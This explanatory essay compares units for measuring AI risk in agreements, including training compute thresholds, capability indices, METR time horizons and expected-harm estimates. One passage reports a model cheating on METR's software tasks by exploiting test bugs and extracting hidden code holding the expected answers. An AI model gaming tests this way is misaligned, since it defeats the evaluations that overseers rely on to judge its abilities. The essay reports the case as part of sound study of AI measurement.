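A language model contains a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model is good at predicting text. The text comes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, each parameter takes part in about six operations, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

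Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token, which in some designs is only a small share of the total. A model with 1 trillion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs:

6 × 10¹² × 15 × 10¹² = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware provides a second estimate. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second if the developer uses a low-precision number format and keeps the chip half busy. With 10,000 of these chips, the same run takes 104 days:

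10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 104 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The developer knows the number of parameters and training tokens, and the owner of the data centre knows how many chips were used and for how long. If they are different companies, an inspector can compare their compute figures. Heim and Koessler add that the owner can confirm the amount of compute without seeing the model's design or training data. Because large runs are expensive, developers plan them carefully and can state the compute figure before they start.

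There is no standard method for measuring training compute. One open question is how to count operations in different number formats, since an operation on shorter numbers takes the hardware less work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting either the operations performed or their equivalent in a common 16-bit format, whichever is higher. A more basic problem for outsiders, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out, is that most well-known commercial developers do not publish their training compute, so the figures in circulation are other people's estimates.

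### Thresholds in laws and treaty proposals

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's 2025 law on frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Both require large developers of models above that threshold to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10²⁶ FLOP for its reporting rules, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

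These laws allow developers to cross the threshold if they accept certain duties, but treaty proposals often ban training above a threshold. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), which Miotti first circulated with Akash Wasil in 2023, calls for a global cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which he describes as around the size of ChatGPT. Under this proposal, only a single international institution could train larger models. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who consider superhuman AI a threat to human survival, propose the same cap in an agreement led by the United States and China.

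| Law or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties to notify, test and report |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | Safety plans and incident reports from large developers |
| Miotti | 10²⁴ | Ban outside one international institution |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Ban |

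The example model, at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have to meet the EU's duties but would fall just below California's threshold. It would use 90 times as much compute as either of the two proposed caps allows.

Other proposals differ even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Only four name a figure, and those would prohibit training at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes proposals to start regulating at levels as low as 10²¹ FLOP. The figures differ so much because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They chose a low cap as a precaution, although DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, had already been trained with three times as much compute.

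All these thresholds apply to one training run, because FLOP from separate runs do not add up the way tonnes of carbon dioxide do. A country that trains ten models with 10²⁴ FLOP each uses as much computation as a neighbour that trains one with 10²⁵, but it gets ten weaker models. Another country that downloads a trained model may also face or cause the same harm as the country that trained it, with no training compute of its own. Governments could publish national totals, but the sum would be a poor guide to the world's risk.

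### Declaring and checking the chips

Others need to know where the chips are before they can trust a declared training run. Scher and colleagues count chips in H100-equivalents, a common unit for chips as CO2e is for gases. The A100, an older Nvidia chip, performs 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format, compared with 989 trillion for the H100, so it counts as 0.32 of an H100. Unlike methane's conversion factor, this one comes directly from the manufacturer's specifications, though it ignores differences in memory.

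The draft treaty covers any connected group of chips totalling more than 16 H100-equivalents, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each government would have to move such groups into declared facilities and submit a register of their location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers. It would have to update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

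New chips are fairly easy to follow because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They expect further work could trace many of the rest, but around a million would remain untraced. Identifying a chip's owner also does not establish which building it is in, and a separate search for large data centres located only 15 per cent of the chips.

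The table shows what a site looks like from outside, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and how long its chips would take to reach two possible caps if each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Visible signs | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers beside a small building | 1 day | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hotel or hospital | 12 days | 3 years |
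| 100 | None, as it fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 32 years |

A training cap of 10²⁶ operations is much easier to check than one of 10²⁴. A site that could exceed the higher cap within a few months draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can detect. Hardware that fits in a shipping container could exceed the lower cap in the same time. To check a low cap, governments would have to rely on sales records, informants and inspections.

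Even the satellite figure is uncertain. It rests on one analysis, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that nobody could rule out a government deliberately hiding a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than researchers can with public data, but the researchers can't confirm this.

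Inspectors can't tell what chips are being used for just by locating them, since the same chip can train a new model or run an old one. Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors continuous access to the facilities. For any run above 10²² FLOP, the government would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. This is far more intrusive than the expert review of a greenhouse gas inventory. Scher and colleagues hope that security features built into chips will eventually replace some inspections, but think the features could take two to five years to develop.

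### Whose compute it is

Suppose a company from country A trains a model in a data centre in country B and sells access to users in country C. The rule for greenhouse gas inventories would assign the whole training run to B, where the chips are. B can inspect the data centre and cut off its power, which is a good reason to make B responsible. But B may know nothing about the model, and the company can copy the trained model to A. If only location counted, A could keep its compute total low while its companies rented chips abroad, much as a country can lower its emissions by importing steel instead of making it.

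Scher and colleagues make each government responsible for "any entity within its jurisdiction", which includes the data centre in B and arguably the company in A. The EU AI Act also brings in C if C is a member state, because the Act applies to models offered in the EU wherever they were trained. This overlap is acceptable in regulation, because a company can obey several governments at once, but a sum of national contributions would count the same run two or three times.

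Developers can also split a run across several sites. *GPT 4.5*, a collection of technical notes, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough computing power to train GPT-4.5. If a developer split a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP equally between two countries, each would host 4.5 × 10²⁵. Under a cap of 5 × 10²⁵, both could report that they had complied, although the model had used nearly twice the permitted amount.

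One solution would be for A to report the whole run and B to report only the chips and the hours they were used. The run would then count toward only one country's total, and inspectors could compare the two declarations. A would need the power to get figures from its companies' foreign operations, and governments would have to agree on the home country of a company with several headquarters or owners.

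### What the count leaves out

In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and then the more capable GPT-5. Epoch AI judges in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 probably used less training compute, although the exact figures are not public. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for its initial training to continue that trend. A treaty that ranked models by training compute would probably have treated GPT-4.5 as a greater risk than GPT-5, even though it was less capable.

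Epoch AI attributes the change to OpenAI's decision to do more post-training on a smaller model. Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training can make a model much more useful without a proportionate increase in compute.

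Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training. In 2024 they found that later training usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and rarely more than 14 per cent. They also thought it impractical to recalculate the figure each time someone adjusted a model. Yet they cite estimates that these adjustments can improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Since developers now use more compute for reinforcement learning, it makes sense to count it, as California's law does. The EU AI Act also counts compute used to improve a model before release.

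Training compute also excludes inference, the computation a model uses when it answers questions. Inference takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If the example model writes an answer of 1,000 tokens, it uses 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. If it first works through the problem in 100,000 tokens, it uses a hundred times as much and may give a much better answer, but its training compute is still 9 × 10²⁵. By the time it has processed 45 trillion tokens for its users, it has used as much computation for inference as for training:

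2 × 10¹² × 45 × 10¹² = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Scher and colleagues think the growing use of inference threatens agreements like theirs. If a model could do catastrophic harm when run with enough computation, governments would have to control how people ran it as well as how developers trained it.

Distillation makes the boundary of a training run even harder to draw. A developer uses a large model to write training material for a smaller one, which acquires some of the large model's abilities. Suppose the example model writes 5 trillion tokens to train a model with 30 billion parameters. The result depends on what the rules include:

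| What counts | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the small model | 6 × 3 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10¹² | 9 × 10²³ |
| Also writing the training material | + 2 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Also training the large model | + 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

Under the first count, the small model is below every cap in the treaty proposals above. Under the second, it exceeds the threshold in the EU AI Act, which does include compute used to generate synthetic data. The third count would treat the small model like imported steel and include the compute used in its whole supply chain. But if a developer distilled ten small models from the same large one, the third count would include the large model's training run ten times.

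Developers also use a lot of compute on work that does not produce a finished model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or inference. A cap on single runs would not affect these experiments if each one stayed under it, even though they help improve the next model.

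### Effective compute as a conversion factor

Over time, researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Effective compute adjusts for this. It is the amount of compute a model would have needed to reach the same performance with the methods of a chosen base year:

effective compute = training compute × (efficiency gain per year)^years

The efficiency gain converts the FLOP of different years into one unit, as a global warming potential (GWP100) does with different gases. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of 3 times a year, but the published range also includes gains of 6 and 16 times a year. The table shows the difference after two years.

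| Efficiency gain per year | Conversion factor after two years | 10²⁶ FLOP in base-year terms | FLOP needed to match a base-year run of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | 36 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 16 times | 256 | 2.6 × 10²⁸ | 3.9 × 10²¹ |

The highest result is 28 times the lowest. By comparison, the uncertainty range for methane's 100-year factor is about 17 to 39, so the top is 2.3 times the bottom. Even replacing GWP100 with GWP20 only triples methane's factor. The IPCC raised the 100-year factor by a third between 1995 and 2013, from 21 to 28, and has changed it little since. If it grew as fast as the lowest estimate for AI, it would rise from 28 to 252 in two years.

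More data could narrow the range for AI, but developers would still disagree about what to measure. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using effective compute to account for better algorithms, but a model's effective compute depends on which performance test is used. One option is loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss changes smoothly as compute increases but is a poor guide to what people can do with the model. Tests of practical skills are a better guide, but their scores can jump suddenly and depend on how testers word the questions.

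The factor can also differ between developers in the same year. Suppose companies in two countries each use 10²⁶ FLOP, but one company's methods are twice as efficient. A shared factor would count the runs as equal, while separate factors would require the companies to reveal how efficient their methods are. Heim and Koessler think this disclosure could expose trade secrets and intensify competition. The value for a particular model can also be measured only after training, which is too late for a government to decide whether to allow the run. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute promising but advise regulators not to use it yet.

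A fixed cap on training compute permits more capable models every year as training becomes more efficient, but lowering the cap to compensate makes it harder to enforce. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a group of 16 H100 chips could stay outside the monitored facilities because it would take two years to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. If training efficiency triples each year, then after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in 80 days. If efficiency grows 16-fold each year, that training run would by then use less compute than the level at which monitoring begins.

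Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes training more efficient. Developers could use only approved methods for monitored runs. This would hold the conversion factor steady, but enforcing it would mean monitoring what thousands of researchers work on. The ban would have to prevent both gradual progress and sudden breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A conversion factor for methane requires no such ban, because research cannot make the gas more potent.

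### A filter for risky models

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism. Heim and Koessler describe training compute as a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute usually improves a model's predictions, better predictions usually make it more capable, and more capable models can usually do more harm, but each link is imperfect. They recommend the thresholds only as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would have to undergo capability tests, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs.

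They compare this to the EU's rules for online platforms, which impose extra duties on any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The number of users is an easy way to decide which platforms to examine, though it doesn't measure how harmful they are. Training compute is also known before a run starts, unlike the finished model's capabilities. Scher and colleagues give a similar reason for their cap, saying they would prefer to limit capabilities directly but that nobody can reliably predict them before training.

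This is a good defence of the EU's approach. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do some unnecessary tests, and the GPT-5 case would matter little as long as both models were above the line. A filter works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, such as the distilled model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Regulators can lower the threshold, but it would then cover more universities and small companies. Falling prices have the same effect even if the threshold stays fixed, since the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Heim and Koessler suggest checking at least every couple of months whether the threshold needs to change. By contrast, the parties to the Paris Agreement will have kept methane's factor for a decade when they have to consider updating it in 2028.

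The defence applies less to a treaty that bans every run above a cap, because a developer could not overturn the ban by showing that its model was safe. The defence also does not make FLOP a common unit for pledges. A filter only has to separate models that need testing from those that probably do not, but governments comparing pledges would need to know how much risk each one removes. If one country lowers its cap from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP and another from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴, both have made a tenfold cut, but the figures do not show which has reduced the danger more.

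## Weighting AI systems by capability or expected harm

Governments care more about what a model can do and how much harm it might cause than about how much computation goes into it. Researchers have proposed units for both capability and harm. These units are more closely related to the danger than FLOP are, but they depend more on the choices of whoever calculates them.

### A single scale for capability

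Developers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. No benchmark stays useful for long, because early models get almost everything wrong and later ones get almost everything right. Epoch AI says it therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

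score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent on it, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise from there. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, models with capabilities of 150, 160 and 170 would score 50, 73 and 88 per cent. Researchers know only the scores, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

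The equation fits equally well if someone adds the same number to every capability and difficulty, or doubles them all and halves the slopes, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of one older benchmark, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's score is 15 per cent higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the new scale, but 35 or 46 per cent higher on the original one, depending on the version of Claude. A promise to keep models 10 per cent below a given score would therefore have no fixed meaning. A 10 per cent cut in emissions is the same cut in tonnes or in pounds, because zero means no emissions in either unit.

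Differences between scores mean more than ratios. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on its index is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) disputes even this in *General capability*, because the equal steps come from the S-shaped curve in the index's equation and other curves can fit the data just as well. He accepts that a different curve would change only the details. He worries more that people design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the index partly reflects which tests they chose to build. He concludes that capability scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another.

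A ranking of models is enough for a rule such as "no model more capable than GPT-5". The rule would need to use a fixed edition of the index, since Epoch AI estimates all the scores together and new results can change old ones. Adding up national contributions takes more than a ranking, because two models that each score 150 cannot together do what one model that scores 300 could.

A model's general capability also differs from how dangerous it is. A model trained only to break into computers might do badly on most of the 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores, and it publishes a separate index for cyber skills. A government could use a separate index for each area, such as cyber and biology, but it would then need conversion factors between them.

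OpenAI sorts models into categories instead. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classes all three models in the family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and none as High in AI self-improvement. These labels help the company choose safeguards, but they are no use as weights in a total, because Sol, the flagship model, gets the same labels as Luna, the cheapest.

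### The length of task a model can finish

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), from the evaluation nonprofit METR, proposed a measure with a more familiar unit, human working time. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people with the relevant expertise take to do tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The researchers time people on a set of tasks, have the model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to its success rate against the time people took. The horizon is where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

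In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends on how testers score such attempts:

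| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% range (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Counts as success | Over 270 | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same tasks. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts is not neutral, because it removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model.

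METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense for measuring how much legitimate work a model can do. It is less suitable for measuring danger, because a model that finds a way around its test environment has shown a skill that could cause harm elsewhere. The rule could also penalise a developer for making a model safer. If the developer trained the model to stop cheating, and it then solved some of those tasks honestly, its measured horizon would rise.

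Smaller choices also change the results. When METR introduced new tasks and testing software in January 2026, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent (METR, 2026). The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the GPT-4 version, although the models had not changed.

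The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking people's failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The measure is therefore better for tracking how fast models improve than for judging whether a particular model is above a limit.

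The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

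The same pledge can look very different on the two capability scales. When Epoch AI launched its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. If a government lowered the limit on its models from 160 points to 150, the limit would fall by 6 per cent on the ECI but by about 75 per cent as a time horizon, because the horizon would halve twice. Lewis regards the two measures as essentially the same picture with a transformed axis, so neither percentage is the true size of the cut.

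METR released a new version of its time horizon measure in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks where success is harder to check. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*).

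Horizons are also shorter when measured on everyday research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's coding agents completed 46 per cent of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. A working week is more than ten times as long as a three-hour task. The figures do not contradict each other, because the two sets of tasks differ. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can mark them, and that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work.

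Outsiders need a developer's cooperation to measure its newest models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also spent 11 weeks reviewing data inside Anthropic. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so a rival government could not repeat the calculation.

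According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed a measure that involves less judgement, the perplexity of a model after pre-training. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next piece of text, and researchers who use the same text can calculate it exactly. But Lewis compares measures of this kind to human reaction times, which are related to intelligence but not proportional to it.

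### Compute weighted by autonomy and reach

Bank regulators weight each of a bank's assets by its risk before they decide how much capital the bank must hold. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts this idea to the systems that AI companies use internally. His Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) is a product of three numbers:

ECAR = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1. A system scores 1 for autonomy if it is as free to act as the most autonomous system in the industry, with unrestricted tools, broad network access and the ability to keep working for long periods. Reach is the share of other systems and users that a system could affect, relative to the most widely deployed model. The table shows scores for two invented models, and for the first model again with more autonomy.

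| | Compute (FLOP) | Autonomy | Reach | ECAR (weighted FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Model B | 1 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Model A with more autonomy | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8.0 × 10²⁵ |

Model B used a fifth of Model A's training compute but scores higher because it acts more freely and reaches more systems. That is an improvement on counting FLOP alone. But the order reverses if Model A's autonomy rises from 0.5 to 0.8, or if a different evaluator rates it at 0.8. Evaluators could well disagree by that much, since in Mehta's own example the plausible autonomy of a single system ranges from 0.55 to 0.85. Together with the range for its reach, this puts the system's ECAR anywhere from 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 6.4 × 10²⁵.

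Mehta would base safeguards on the upper end of the range, so a company that discloses less faces stricter rules. He expects companies to game the scores anyway, and recommends standard tables for assigning the factors, publication of both the company's score and the standard one, and outside audits. Governments that score their own companies' systems would have the same incentive to choose low values.

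The factors also change when competitors advance. If a rival deploys a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, every other system's autonomy factor halves, and Model B's ECAR drops from 7.2 × 10²⁵ to 3.6 × 10²⁵ without any change to Model B. A government that had promised to halve its ECAR could then meet its target without doing anything. Mehta considers the moving scale appropriate for a regulator that watches the whole industry, and it may be, but a pledge needs a factor that stays fixed from the first year to the last. Methane's factor also depends on what else is in the air, but the estimates in Myhre and colleagues put the change at no more than 20 per cent by 2100.

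Because ECAR multiplies its factors, a highly capable system in complete isolation scores zero, since its reach is zero, even though someone could connect it to other systems the next day. Mehta therefore sets a small minimum reach for the most capable models, which gives governments one more number to negotiate. The formula also treats a doubling of compute as equal to a doubling of autonomy. The physics of forcing justifies multiplication in a global warming potential, but no comparable theory or data supports it in ECAR. Mehta presents ECAR as an estimate that regulators would have to calibrate in a pilot.

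### Expected harm and probability thresholds

Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs $10 billion from 2 to 3 per cent. The expected harm from the model is then:

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million a year

Expected harm would be the most meaningful unit, because it puts cyberattacks, biological weapons and accidents on the same scale, in dollars or lives. It is the counterpart of the global damage potential for greenhouse gases, but it requires even more forecasts.

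Risk modellers usually break the chance into parts. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, did this for cyberattacks in a 2025 report. Experts estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do, and a simulation combined the estimates. This makes each estimate easier to discuss, but the errors multiply. If each of four such figures could be double or half the best estimate, and the errors are independent, the product would typically be off by a factor of 4 (2 to the power of √4). The $100 million could then be anything from $25 million to $400 million.

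There is no past record of the worst outcomes to learn from. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median forecaster with an excellent record on other questions gave 0.38 per cent. The two groups had months to exchange arguments and still differed by a factor of eight. If two governments differed that much, one could value the same pledge eight times as highly as the other.

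Some researchers would nevertheless set a limit on risk itself. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes a proposal by Koessler and others to estimate a model's risk from data on the harm it leads to, and to treat any risk above a set threshold as intolerable. A regulator would then not have to guess how much compute or which skill makes a model dangerous, and developers could meet the limit with whatever safeguards work best. Aviation regulators already use such limits for aircraft systems, where a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, on the order of one in a billion flight hours.

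Aircraft engineers can test components and learn from many millions of flights. Bova and colleagues like the idea of risk thresholds but find them hard to adopt at present, because the data on harm are missing. A few years without a disaster would not supply these data. If the true yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent, the chance of ten years without one is 90 per cent. If the true chance is 5 per cent, it is still 60 per cent:

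0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A government could therefore claim a risk of 1 per cent when the true risk was 5 per cent, and after a decade its rivals would probably have no disaster to cite as evidence against the claim.

Tests of dangerous capabilities provide evidence sooner, but only of a minimum. Testers record the most dangerous thing they have seen a model do, and it may be capable of worse. Bova and colleagues place danger on a single scale and calculate the chance that tests miss a model that has crossed a threshold:

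chance of missing it = e^(−sensitivity × distance past the threshold)

If the tests have a sensitivity of 0.5 per unit of danger and the model is 2 units past the threshold, the chance that the tests miss this is e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. Doubling the sensitivity reduces the chance to 14 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that the sensitivity is hard to know, and it may fall as models move beyond what existing tests cover. They recommend dividing investment between tests near today's capabilities and tests for more severe dangers. An estimate of expected harm based only on current tests would tend to be too low.

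### Whether national risks add up

Even if each country's risk were known, governments would still have to combine the figures. Suppose AI developed in country A has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and AI developed in country B has a 1 per cent chance. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.95 × 0.99 = 5.95 per cent

Adding the two chances gives 6 per cent, which is close enough because both are small and the chance of two catastrophes in one year is tiny. With chances of 30 and 40 per cent, addition would give 70 per cent, but the correct answer would be 58 per cent.

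The assumption of independence is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. In models of AI races that Bova and colleagues review, companies typically compete by sacrificing safety, so one country's policy can change the risk in another. Mehta also warns that strict rules could push frontier development into countries with weaker ones. The figures below are invented:

| | Country A | Country B | Either |
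|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pledge | 5% | 1% | 5.95% |
| A adds safeguards, B does not react | 2% | 1% | 2.98% |
| A adds safeguards, B rushes to overtake | 2% | 3% | 4.94% |
| A bans development, developers move to B | 1% | 6% | 6.94% |

In the third row, the risk in A's inventory falls by 3 percentage points, but world risk falls by only 1. In the last row, A's inventory shows the largest cut, but world risk is higher than before. A steelworks that moves abroad causes the same kind of error in emissions accounts. But a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, whereas an AI project may become more dangerous if it moves to a country with weaker supervision.

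Adding up separate risks is also misleading when systems can fail together. Companies build on similar model designs and use the same cloud providers and software tools. Mehta notes that a trick for getting around one company's safeguards may also work on its competitors' systems. Suppose ten countries each have a 1 per cent chance of failure per year. If the failures are independent, there is a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one. If all ten depend on the same faulty component, there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them fail together. The national figures add up to 10 per cent in both cases, but ten simultaneous failures could do far more than ten times the damage of one, because no country could spare help for the others.

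In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes aggregate-effort problems from weakest-link problems. In an aggregate-effort problem, the result depends on the total of what all countries do. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is the standard example. In a weakest-link problem, the result depends on the country that does least. The world could not eradicate smallpox, for instance, until the last infected country had stopped its spread, however much the others had spent.

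AI risk includes both kinds of problem. If cheap models make fraud easier, every country that blocks fraudulent use reduces total harm a little, and the reductions add up. But suppose nine countries require developers to stop their models from helping with biological weapons, while a tenth lets a company publish an equally capable model without safeguards. Anyone with suitable hardware can download that model, so the nine have gained little.

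A total is misleading for the second kind of risk. If each country had a safeguard score from 0 to 10, nine countries with 10 points and one with none would have a total of 90. Ten countries with 8 points each would have only 80, but they may be much better protected, because a malicious user couldn't go to a country without safeguards. For such a risk, the lowest score and whether every country with frontier developers has joined both matter more than the total.

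### Safety spending and testing hours

Governments could also pledge effort, such as money or staff for safety research. Spending is easier than risk to count and to assign to a country, and it can be added across countries after converting currencies. But nobody knows how much risk a dollar removes. In climate policy, critics could compare the cost with a physical result and show that buyers were paying many times the cost of destroying HFC-23. Without such a result, a wasteful programme looks better than a cheaper one that works equally well, because it spends more.

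The boundary of safety work is also unclear. OpenAI reports that the workweeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent from January to September 2026. Part of the increase came from new staff, and the rest came from researchers who moved from other work. The shift is probably real, especially since growth picked up after OpenAI's response to a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But if a pledge depended on this number, a company could raise it by relabelling product reliability work as safety work. And if the rest of the company's research grew just as fast, the share spent on safety would not change.

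Mehta tries to improve on raw hours with a weighted count of red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. He multiplies the hours by one factor for the testers' independence and another for their access to the model. In his invented example, three groups log 1,680 hours:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
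| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The total is well below the 1,000 weighted hours that Mehta suggests for the riskiest systems. If governments instead gave the company's own team an independence factor of 0.7, its hours would count as 840 and the total would rise to 1,068, which is enough to pass. Mehta says his access weights are placeholders, and that a thoroughly tested model is not always safer, though an untested one is more uncertain.

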